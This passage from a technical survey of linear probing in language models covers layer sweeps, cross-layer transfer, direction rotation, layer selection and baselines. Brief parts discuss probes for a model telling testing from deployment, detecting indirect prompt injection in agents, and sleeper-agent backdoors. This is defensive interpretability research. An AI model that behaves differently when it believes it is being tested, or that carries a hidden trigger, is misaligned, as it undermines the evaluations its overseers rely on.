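Most of the tests so far kept the layer fixed and changed the inputs. Researchers can also keep the inputs fixed and change the layer, in two ways. In a layer sweep, they fit a new probe at each layer and score it there. In a cross-layer test, they fit a probe at one layer and apply it unchanged to activations from another. Repeating this for every pair of layers gives a transfer matrix with layers in place of domains.

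A sweep shows which layers represent the property in a form a probe can detect, and a cross-layer test shows whether that form stays the same between layers. The two results can differ. For example, probes for a model's preferences, described below, worked to some extent at every layer tested, but those trained on early layers transferred poorly to late ones.

### Why one layer tends to agree with the next

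Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, neighbouring layers are likely to agree. If h(ℓ) is the activation entering layer ℓ, and f is what the layer adds, then

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f(h(ℓ))

Now average this over true statements and over false ones, and subtract. Let δ(ℓ) be the difference between the two average activations, and c(ℓ) the difference between the layer's two average contributions. For any probe direction w,

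w·δ(ℓ+1) = w·δ(ℓ) + w·c(ℓ)

The gap between the average scores of true and false statements shrinks only if a layer's contribution cancels part of it. Suppose layer 4 of a 32-layer model adds a truth signal and no later layer changes it. Probes would then succeed after each of the 29 layers from 4 to 32, although the model computed the signal only once.

Later layers can still obscure the signal by adding unrelated variation along w, but this may take many layers. For example, a gap of 4 standard deviations after layer 4 gives an AUROC of 0.998. If each of the next 28 layers adds independent noise with a fifth of the original standard deviation, the final AUROC is still 0.97.

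Success at 29 layers therefore counts as far fewer than 29 independent confirmations, and a confound that enters the residual stream early will persist just as a genuine signal would.

Real layers do erase some of what they receive. Csordás, Manning and Potts measured this in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). They computed the cosine between each layer's contribution and the residual stream. A negative value suggests that the layer erases features, and a positive value suggests that it strengthens existing ones. After the first few layers, the cosine was mostly negative until around the middle of the network, where it turned positive and the contributions became much smaller relative to the residual stream.

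The measure is coarse because it registers only the erasure when a layer erases one feature and adds another, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of a model, later layers' contributions changed little, though the output did change. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites a finding that models keep 72–95% of their prediction accuracy when researchers delete or swap adjacent layers. Agreement among late layers therefore seems to be the weakest evidence in a sweep.

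A failed cross-layer test is harder to interpret. The layers in between may have replaced the signal with a different one. Or the signal may be intact but the noise may have changed, which can make the test fail because LDA and logistic regression choose their directions partly to cancel noise. Comparing difference-in-means directions as well helps distinguish these cases.

### A sweep over nine kinds of statement

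Poulis and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct layer by layer on nine kinds of statement. Three require only facts about cities: plain statements, negated ones, and two facts joined by "and". Three require counting cities in a list of two, five or six, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". The last three are equations with one, two or three operations, such as 37 + 15 = 52, and wrong answers are off by at most 10.

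Probes for the factual statements and the two-city lists were almost perfect from the early or middle layers. Probes for equations and longer lists improved only in much later layers. At layer 12, for example, the probe for one-operation equations had an AUROC of only about 0.65. The two-city lists probably resemble the factual statements because the model can check each city without counting. The score dropped when the lists had three cities, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference.

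The sweep on plain statements does not show the reversal that occurs on negated statements at layers 4 to 10. To find out why it occurs, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance was explained by Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction and by the one that flips under negation. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the flipping direction, whose share was falling.

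This supports the earlier explanation that the balance between the two directions changes with depth. Bürger and colleagues studied only layer 12, in a closely related model. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth.

The probe directions changed too. For the factual statements and two-city lists, directions from early layers differed from one another, while those from late layers were more alike. This convergence was weaker for equations and longer lists.

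### Harder statements and added instructions

At layer 25, probes trained on plain statements worked well on negated and joined ones but poorly on the longer lists. Training on two-city lists didn't help, as the resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. Similarly, a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

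Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions fail when a statement requires intermediate results. For five-city lists, the gap between 0.57 and 0.82 shows that the activations held some linear information that the transferred probe missed. A simpler explanation for the hardest equations is that the model may be unable to determine whether they are correct. The researchers didn't measure the model's own answers, so we can't check this. The harder statements are also longer, and the equation probes had only 700 training examples for 4,096 weights.

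The researchers also added instructions, putting a question ("Is the following correct?") before each statement and the word "Answer:" after it. For factual statements, the probe directions with instructions were almost perpendicular to those without them in the early and middle layers, but different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions. The instructions also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-operation equations transferred only weakly to factual statements without instructions, but averaged an AUROC of 0.96 with them.

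The effect seems to require both the question and the cue to answer it. In one control, replacing the question with "Read the following sentence" or with nonsense words also changed the directions, but less, and left transfer about the same as without instructions. In another, keeping the question but dropping "Answer" gave directions close to the original ones.

The probe may be detecting the verdict word that the model is about to write after "Answer:". That word would be the same for a correct sum and a correct fact, which would explain the better transfer. Randomizing which word stands for "correct" would test this.

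Probes also transferred poorly to the counting statements in the other three models (one Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters). Instructions helped probes trained on equations in the Llama models, but mainly helped probes trained on counting in the Gemma models.

### Probes for a model's preferences

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., ICML 2026) includes both a layer sweep and a full cross-layer matrix. The researchers repeatedly showed Gemma-3-27B two tasks and asked it to choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included maths problems, ordinary requests and harmful ones. The researchers used the choices to calculate a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model prefers.

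They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the activation at the marker that ends the user's turn. Because utilities are numbers rather than yes-or-no labels, they scored the probe by the correlation between its predictions and the actual values. The correlation was 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on topics left out of training.

The researchers next told the model to adopt one of six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the default assistant. If the assistant's probe always predicted the assistant's preferences, its predictions should have had about the same correlation with the evil persona's utilities, but the correlation was +0.24. For all 42 ordered pairs of the seven characters, including the assistant, the predictions of the first character's probe had a higher correlation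 with the second character's utilities than the first character's own utilities did.

This is good evidence that the probe responds to something besides the text of the task, but 0.24 is a weak correlation. The abstract on the ICML website for *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes the representation as "largely shared across personas", but in the fuller text, Gilg and colleagues claim only that some preference information transfers. In a version of Qwen-3.5-122B that they fine-tuned to be sadistic, transfer failed in both directions, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05.

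They also steered the model's choices by adding the probe direction to the activations of one task's tokens and subtracting it from those of the other. At layer 23, the model chose the first task about 1% of the time at one end of the range of steering strengths they tested and 99% at the other. A random direction had no effect. Steering also worked under every persona, and it could make the evil persona pick a harmless task, so the direction doesn't simply increase obedience to the persona's instructions.

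The steering result has two limits. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted utilities slightly better than in Gemma, but steering changed the choice rate by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. When the researchers erased the direction from Gemma's activations, the model's choices stayed the same 98–99% of the time, so although the direction can influence choices, Gemma doesn't seem to depend on it alone.

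### Two blocks of layers

Gilg and colleagues fitted new probes at 20 layers between layer 2 and layer 59. The correlation was already about 0.6 at layer 2, rose smoothly to a plateau at layers 26 to 35, and then fell slowly.

In the cross-layer comparison, however, probe directions from layers 2 to 17 formed one loosely related group, and those from layers 29 to 59 formed another. Within the later group, any two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and neighbouring ones at least 0.8. Directions from different groups were nearly perpendicular. A probe from one late layer predicted almost as well on the other late layers, but early probes did poorly on late activations and vice versa.

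The early probes may be detecting something other than preference, such as a task's topic. A text-embedding model with no access to Gemma's preferences also predicted the utilities, though less well than Gemma's activations did. Repeating the persona test at an early layer could show whether the early probes detect preference.

Gilg and colleagues conclude that a single preference axis stays stable across most of the network. The late block supports this only loosely, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Steering also worked best at layer 23, before that block begins, and had little effect after layer 35.

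A further experiment suggests that much of the late signal is left over from earlier processing. The researchers ran the prompt with the two tasks in the opposite order, copied the activation at the end-of-turn marker, and pasted it into the original prompt. This reversed the model's choice more than half the time at layers 28 to 34 but almost never from layer 35 onwards, even though probes at the same token could still detect the preference well past layer 35.

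The number of layers at which a probe works can therefore be a poor measure of how long the model uses the signal. It is also weak evidence for transfer across personas. The average transfer correlation was about 0.44 at each of the five layers tested, from 25 to 53, but all five are close to or within the late block, where the directions are similar anyway.

### How far concept directions rotate

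Directions often change between layers. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured this for 17 concepts, such as deception, urgency and negation, in 29 models (493 concept–model pairs). At each layer, Henry calculated the difference in means between the two classes, using about 250 pairs of sentences, and how well it separated them. Separation usually peaks at several depths, and Henry divided the layers into segments at the low points between peaks, a method from *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026).

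Henry then compared the direction at the start of each segment with the direction at its end. The cosine averaged 0.285 over the 493 pairs, an angle of about 73 degrees. The cosine was below 0.1 for 15.4% of the pairs.

Henry also estimated each direction from two separate halves of the examples at the same layer, because two estimates of the same direction from limited data never match exactly. In seven models, the average cosine between the two estimates was 0.970. If the concept directions did not rotate, the start-to-end cosine should have been about this high.

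That comparison makes the rotation look somewhat larger than it is. Henry measured the 0.970 at the layer where the classes were furthest apart, while estimates from the start of a segment are noisier. In an eighth model, Gemma-2-2B, the two halves agreed at only 0.760 at the best layer. The average also depends on where the segments end, because a direction can rotate more over a longer segment. Henry also ignored the sign of the cosine, so a direction that reversed completely would count as unchanged. Even so, noise is unlikely to explain a drop from 0.970 to 0.285.

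An old probe may still be useful after a large rotation. Suppose the layers in a segment only add a new class difference at right angles to the original one. For the cosine to fall to 0.285, the added difference must be 3.4 times as long as the original. But the gap along the original direction is unchanged, so without extra noise the old probe works as well as before.

If the noise is equal in all directions, though, the old probe would keep only 28.5% of the separation that the best new probe achieves. If the new probe separates the classes by 4 standard deviations, the old one would still have an AUROC of 0.79. The loss in a real model could be smaller or larger, so researchers should measure transfer directly instead of inferring it from the cosine.

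In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to models later developed from those base models. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

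### A special layer that was only a deeper one

If directions rotate within a segment and then settle, the best place to take a probe might be just after the segment ends, at what Henry calls the handoff layer. To test this, Henry erased the concept direction there and measured how much of the separation between the classes remained at the model's final layer. Erasing at the handoff layer removed more of this separation than erasing at the layer of peak separation in 341 of 493 pairs (69%).

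However, the handoff layer always comes at or after the peak, and erasing the signal later leaves the model fewer layers to rebuild it before the final measurement. A fair comparison needs another layer at about the same depth as the handoff layer.

When Henry used one control layer for each handoff layer, at matched depth, the handoff layers won in 263 of 493 pairs (53%), which is indistinguishable from chance. Henry's first attempt at this control had seemed to confirm the advantage, with the handoff layers winning in 361 of 382 pairs. But most concepts have several segments, so that experiment erased the direction at an average of 2.57 handoff layers and at only one control layer, which was also relatively shallow.

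The revised paper, from August 2026, withdraws the claim that the handoff layer is special. The corrected control also has a weakness. Because no layer follows the last segment, most of the comparisons used some control layers from inside a segment. But the handoff layer's advantage disappears when depth is matched, so there is no reason to prefer it to nearby layers. The rotation measurements are separate and unaffected.

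### Choosing a layer without the test data

Choosing the best layer on the test set can inflate its score considerably. If each of 32 layers had a true AUROC of 0.70 and the measured scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest measured score would average about 0.80. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real inflation should be smaller.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much choosing a layer on test data inflates the best score in models trained on recordings of brain activity. The score rose by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine cases, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the final output but fell behind when the researchers chose the layer on separate validation data. In 11 cases, an intermediate layer still won. The largest of these gains also appeared in an untrained copy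 of the model, so it came from the architecture rather than from training.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports almost no inflation for Qwen2-7B, with an AUC of 0.910 from ordinary cross-validation and 0.905 from nested cross-validation. This is weak reassurance, because the ordinary version used a fixed number of dimensions, so the comparison doesn't show how much picking the best setting on the test data would have inflated the AUC.

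Tsatsos's October 2026 paper on harmful requests describes a nested procedure in detail. The 450 prompts fall into eight groups, each containing safe and unsafe prompts with similar alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". The procedure has four steps.

1. Set one group aside for testing.
2. At every layer, fit a difference-in-means probe on six of the remaining seven groups and score it on the seventh. Repeat until each of the seven has been the one scored, and keep the layer with the best average.
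3. Train a logistic regression probe at that layer on all seven groups.
4. Score this probe on the group set aside in step 1.

Tsatsos repeated this for each of the eight groups and averaged the results. The layer is chosen without using the test group, so the score isn't inflated by picking a layer that happens to work well on that group. The average measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than the performance of one particular layer.

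The chosen layer varied with the training groups. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was between 17 and 19 in seven of the eight runs and 27 in the other. For Qwen2.5-14B, it ranged from 27 to 45. Using one fixed layer per model gave nearly the same results, so many layers apparently work about equally well.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar spread. Over 50 random splits of the data, its nested procedure chose layer 30 most often (16 times), followed by layer 29 (13 times). The scores at neighbouring layers were statistically indistinguishable, so reporting only "layer 30" would suggest more precision than the data support.

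When data are scarce, cross-validation on the training set is a simpler way to choose a layer. Bajwa and Poesio chose the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC for a difference-in-means probe, and kept matched pairs together when they split the data. This method doesn't use the test data to choose the layer, but it favours layers that work on the training domain. On Poulis and colleagues' plain statements, this rule could easily select an early layer where probes are nearly perfect but fail on negation.

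To find a layer that generalises, a researcher needs at least three domains: one to train the probe, another to choose the layer and a third to test the result. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) looks at how to detect malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. For practical use, it similarly suggests choosing the layer on a small, separate set of labelled attacks. Its main results instead use the layer that scored best on the held-out test, so they show how strong the signal can be but not how well a layer chosen in advance would do.

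### What the depth of the best layer can show

Researchers sometimes treat the best layer as the place where a model represents a concept. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) compared the depth of this layer across 11 models, using probes built from Nguyen and colleagues' contrasting questions. Depth is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. The last column shows how often each model was right when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt came from testing or deployment, excluding replies that gave neither answer.

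| Model | Depth of best layer | AUROC there | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.330 | 0.711 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.960 | 0.791 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.970 | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.560 | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.021 | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.031 | 0.730 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.885 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.976 | 0.660 | 0.610 |
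| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.304 | 0.586 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.375 | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.430 | 0.694 | 0.515 |

In the Qwen and Gemma families, the best layer tends to be late in smaller models and early in larger ones, except in the smallest Qwen model. The two Llama models show no such shift. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the difference between testing and deployment more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available from early layers.

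The most extreme result suggests a simpler explanation based on vocabulary. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so by Manek's definition a depth of 0.021 is the first layer. Manek took the activations before each layer's attention step, so at the first layer they are the tokens' starting vectors, which contain no information about context. Their average over the prompt depends on which tokens occur and how often. The AUROC of 0.754 must therefore come from vocabulary, and Noël found that vocabulary alone almost perfectly separates the two classes in the usual test set for this task.

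Small changes in AUROC can also move the peak to a distant layer. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. If an early and a late layer differ by less than that, the higher score could be due to chance. Showing the whole curve with error bars would be more informative than reporting only its peak.

The depth of the peak did not reliably predict behaviour either. Among the Qwen models, the two with the latest peaks had slightly below 50% accuracy when asked directly, while the two with the earliest peaks had 59% and 62%. But the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had a late peak and the highest accuracy of all, at 77%.

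Some evidence supports comparing layers across models by relative depth. When Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps between the layers of a shallower and a deeper Qwen model, layers at the same relative depth matched best. But a particular signal can still peak at different relative depths in different models. In the study of malicious instructions, the best layer was very early in Qwen3.5-9B and somewhat later in the 27-billion-parameter version.

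Comparing properties within one model is more reliable, because the number of layers and the training are the same. Poulis and colleagues found that linear probes could be used to tell whether simple factual statements were true several layers earlier than they could for equations. This suggests that the layers in between make the truth of equations accessible to a linear probe, though the model may have worked out the answer earlier.

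The best layer for reading a signal may also differ from the best layer for changing it. In Gemma-3-27B, the preference probe was most accurate at layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23. This may be because the two experiments used different tokens. Steering changed activations at the task tokens, while the probe read them at the end-of-turn marker. The model has to carry information about the tasks to that marker before a probe can read it there.

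## Baselines: how high a probe score must be to mean anything

In Manek's experiment, vocabulary alone was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.754 at the first layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. To interpret a score, researchers compare it with the score that a probe or simpler predictor can reach without the signal they are looking for. The table lists five common baselines.

| Baseline | What researchers change | What a clear win over it excludes |
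|---|---|---|
| Shuffled or random labels | The labels | The probe fits noise or memorises its examples |
| Untrained network | The model's weights | The architecture alone makes the label readable |
| Random direction | The probe's weights | Almost any direction separates the classes |
| Text-only classifier | The input, which is words instead of activations | The wording gives the label away |
| Output confidence | What they control for | The probe repeats what the output already shows |

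### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest check is to assign the labels to the examples at random and train the probe again. If the new probe still beats chance on held-out examples by a clear margin, something is wrong with the procedure. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how high a score luck can produce, provided each repeat includes the same search over layers used for the real probe. This check doesn't catch probes that rely on a confound, because shuffling also breaks the link between the label and the confound.

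Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a harder comparison. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

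| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's extra tenth of a point means little, because the network could memorise almost any labelling of the words. The network also tended to tag words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, a mistake the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" into a category that the model had not assigned.

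Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). It may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

Critics accepted the need for a baseline but objected to the control task. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, which makes it quite unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48% on a control task, 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By that measure, the method was the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated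 the opposite.

Control scores are hard to interpret because activations contain the identity of the word. A score therefore reflects both how well the probe can memorise and how easily it can recognise words in a given layer. As an alternative, Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by its complexity as well as its accuracy. A property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

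When a label applies to a whole text, as truth does, the control should target the shortcut a probe is most likely to take, which may not be memorising single words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes on a model's written reasoning. The probes predict which activations from the reasoning work when researchers copy them into another run, and activations from early positions work more often. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so a control probe can learn only that early positions work more often. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

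### Untrained networks and random features

Probing an untrained network of the same design shows how much of a score comes from the architecture and the input. Hewitt and Liang placed an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on it reached 96.3% accuracy. A probe on ELMo's trained second layer scored only 0.3 points higher, so on accuracy alone, training seems to have added almost nothing. But the probe on the untrained network was much less selective (20.6 against 31.4), which suggests that it relied more on identifying words.

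Random features can work surprisingly well, and Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and curved functions can add up to a nearly straight line. Let z be an object's horizontal position, between −1 and 1, and suppose that a network has only the features sin z and sin 2z. Neither is proportional to z, but

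z ≈ (8 sin z − sin 2z)/6

is correct to within 3% over the whole range. A random network won't have such convenient features, but if it has enough random curves, a probe can find weights that do the same job. For any sufficiently smooth quantity, a wide enough set of random features allows linear decoding to any desired accuracy.

The researchers ran a simulation to find how wide a random network must be for linear probes to recover two hidden numbers from it. They passed the numbers through 256 fixed random cosine curves and then through a small neural network with random weights. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variance in the hidden numbers that the probe's predictions explain. R² was close to 1 by a width of about 100 units. At that width, probes did no better on a network trained to report the two numbers.

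This result does not necessarily undermine every probe of a language model, even though each activation has thousands of dimensions. Two smooth coordinates are easier to predict than whether a statement is true. Replacing "France" with "Australia" makes a true statement about Paris false, and an untrained network has no information about where Paris is. Random features are a more serious rival explanation for properties that vary smoothly with the input, such as length or position. Apart from the simulation, all of the study's experiments were on vision models.

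In the main experiment, Kutluozen and colleagues drew cartoon scenes with four people and two animals and used probes to try to recover their 12 position coordinates from DINOv3, an image model. The probes had an average R² of 0.88 on the trained model and 0.33 on an untrained copy. Both sets of probes used the same fixed penalty, which was too strong for the untrained copy's weaker features. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the untrained copy's score to 0.66, so a baseline needs as much tuning as the probe it is compared with.

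### Predicting the activations from the property

A probe can decode a property accurately whether the property accounts for most of the variation in the activations or is one faint pattern among many. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests to distinguish these cases. The most important one reverses the regression, predicting the activations from the property.

Let f be the activation and z the list of known factors, such as the 12 coordinates. Find the matrix W and the constant vector c that best predict f from z. Reverse predictivity is

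reverse R² = 1 − (average of ‖f − Wz − c‖²) / (average of ‖f − f̄‖²)

where f̄ is the average activation. Suppose an activation has three unrelated coordinates with variances of 1, 6 and 3, and the first is exactly the factor of interest. A probe can read the factor perfectly, so the ordinary R² is 1. But the factor explains only 1 unit of variance out of 10, so the reverse R² is 0.1.

A single factor can explain variance along only one direction, so even a dominant factor may be unable to reach a score of 1. Here, the most variable direction has 6 of the 10 units of variance, so the maximum score is 0.6. The factor's score of 0.1 is about 17% of that maximum. With r independent factors, the maximum is the share of variance in the first r principal components.

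In the simulation, random and trained networks were equally easy to decode at large widths but had very different reverse scores. The reverse R² levelled off at about 0.2 for random networks. For trained networks with 1,024 units, it was 0.99 with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 without one, although the ordinary R² was 1.000 in both cases. A training detail such as this penalty can therefore change how prominent a signal is without changing how accurately it can be decoded.

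DINOv3 fell in between, with a reverse R² of 0.18, compared with 0.02 for its untrained copy. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained model reached 35% of its ceiling and the untrained copy reached 5%. On photographs of faces, trained models reached 28–36% of the ceiling and untrained ones reached 7–11%.

Another test, spectral concentration, measures whether activations vary most along directions that are linear functions of the factors. DINOv3's first 17 principal components contained 90% of the variance that the positions could predict, while its untrained copies needed 55 to 59.

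The remaining test is transfer between domains. The researchers drew scenes in two visual styles, trained probes on one style and tested them on the other. The average correlation between predicted and actual positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. They call the contribution of training style-invariant because the gap between the two models stayed at about 0.4. That is generous, since even after they rescaled the trained model's predictions to suit the new style, R² was only 0.16 for transfer one way and 0.31 for the other. But the untrained model's R² was 0.01 and 0.02, so the directions found in the trained model carried over to some extent.

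A real signal can have a low reverse score. Larger DINOv3 models were easier to decode but had lower reverse scores, presumably because they represent more things besides position. On two standard image benchmarks, the trained model was easier to decode than the untrained one but had a lower reverse R². In language models, the shift that Lee, Seo and Lim found between factual and hallucinated text lies along a direction that accounts for less than 3% of the total variance, so its reverse R² must be below 0.03, though a signal that weak may be good enough for a safety monitor.

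### Encoding probes

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, use the same reversal to compare features with one another. Their encoding probe predicts activations from several sets of features at once. They then leave out one set, fit the probe again, and calculate

contribution of a feature set = unexplained variance without it − unexplained variance with every set

This puts different features on a common scale, which decoding scores can't do. In wav2vec2, a speech model, leaving out phonetic features increased the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker's identity did. Yet ordinary probes identified the speaker more accurately, with 94.5% balanced accuracy against 70.3% for the speech sound, each at its best layer. In a version trained to recognise speakers, phonetic features explained almost none of the variance in the last few layers, although probes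 could still decode speech sounds there at well above the baseline.

Encoding probes also help separate correlated features. Many words nearly always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammatical category may be identifying words instead. If so, removing grammatical features from the encoding probe should make no difference as long as word features remain. In BERT, a text model, and in two speech models, removing either set increased the unexplained variance. Word features contributed more but did not account for all of the grammatical signal.

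The same method could test a truth probe by predicting activations from truth, familiarity and negation together, and then again without truth. This would need data in which these features vary separately. If every true statement were familiar and every false one unfamiliar, leaving out either feature would not make the predictions worse. Shen and colleagues also warn that a feature set's contribution depends on how many dimensions it has, so a detailed description of the words has an advantage over a single true-or-false label. Their probes are linear, so they can miss curved relationships.

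### Random directions

Comparing a probe with random directions tests whether its particular direction matters. It may not matter when two classes are very far apart, because a random direction can also separate them. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the difference between the class averages. If the classes are 100 standard deviations apart and the noise is equal in all directions, a random direction will typically separate them by about 1.6 standard deviations, for an AUROC of roughly 0.87, or 0.13 if it points the wrong way.

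This may be why Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes worked despite their unrelated training pairs. According to Barez and colleagues, triggered and normal activations may form clusters so distinct that many directions separate them. The probe would then be a good detector, but its success would be weak evidence that its direction represents danger. A fair comparison would use many random directions, choosing the layer and sign of each the same way as for the probe.

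### Text-only classifiers

A classifier given only the words, like the one that nearly matched Nabi's probes, can expose a confound without any new data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a classifier that reads the prompt and always guessing the more common label.

The margin between a probe and a simple text baseline can be small. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares sycophancy probes with a classifier based on how distinctive each word in the response is. In Gemma-3-12B, the word classifier reached an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, within 0.01 to 0.03 of the activation probes. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 0.88 and 0.84, within 0.03 to 0.08. By contrast, *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode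 It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that probes for important steps in a model's reasoning beat a regression on all the surface features by a large margin.

A text-only classifier can't score above 0.5 when both labels have the same text, as when Hollinsworth and colleagues' two models give identical denials.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 0.03 over a text classifier means one thing if the classifier scores 0.50 and another if it scores 0.96. In October 2026, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposed a scale that takes this into account. The floor is the best score that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The headroom is the gap between them, and the probe's share of it is

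U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 if the probe only matches the floor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

Garg applied this to Marks and Tegmark's transfer from number comparisons to Spanish–English translations. For the floor, he trained classifiers on short sequences of letters and words in the number statements and tested the one he had selected on the translations. It was 49% accurate, which is chance. The probes were 97% accurate, and the ceiling is 1 because the statement and knowledge of the world settle its truth. So

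U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.48/0.51 = 0.94

The floor's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.44 to 0.55, but U stays between 0.93 and 0.95 across it.

When Garg trained and tested the classifier on the same kind of number statement, it was 97–99% accurate, because the answer can be predicted from the wording of the numbers. Even a perfect probe score within those datasets would therefore be almost meaningless. But wording learned from numbers doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, so the probe must be using something else when it transfers from one to the other.

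Garg recalculated several other well-known results. The scores below are accuracies, except for the New York locations, where they are R². Some values of U come from unrounded scores.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, from numbers to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Othello squares as "mine" or "theirs" | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Othello squares as black or white | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
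| Locations in New York City (Llama-2-70B) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| A user's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| A user's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

The Othello baseline is a classifier that uses which player placed each disc but ignores later flips. It scores higher than the linear probe for black and white, so that probe provides no evidence that the model tracks flips. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" does provide evidence, because it achieves most of the improvement over the baseline that accounting for flips makes possible.

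Place names in New York often include a borough or a number that helps to locate them. The probe score for Llama-2-70B is within the confidence interval of a baseline that uses only the spelling of the names, and the score for Llama-2-7B, 0.22, is below it. On a larger scale, the same comparison supports the claim that Llama-2 represents geography. Spelling alone gave an R² of 0.61 for places in the world and 0.46 for places in the United States, and the probes explained 63–77% of the variance that remained.

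The probes for users' attributes were trained on conversations in which language models played people of a given age, gender, education or social class. The role-players made these attributes so obvious that a classifier given only the user's messages was 91–98% accurate. This leaves so little room for improvement that a difference of one or two points changes U a lot, so Garg compares the raw scores instead. The data can't settle whether the model has an internal picture of its user.

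### When a lower score is not a weaker signal

The ceiling matters too, especially when comparing domains. Garg trained small transformers to combine simulated studies of the same effect. Weighting the studies properly requires estimating how much the true effect varies between them. A probe for the studies' combined precision had an R² of 0.64 on familiar data but only 0.40 on data with noisier studies. This drop reflects less informative inputs rather than a worse representation. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's share of the headroom between them was 0.78 on the familiar data and 0.82 on the new data.

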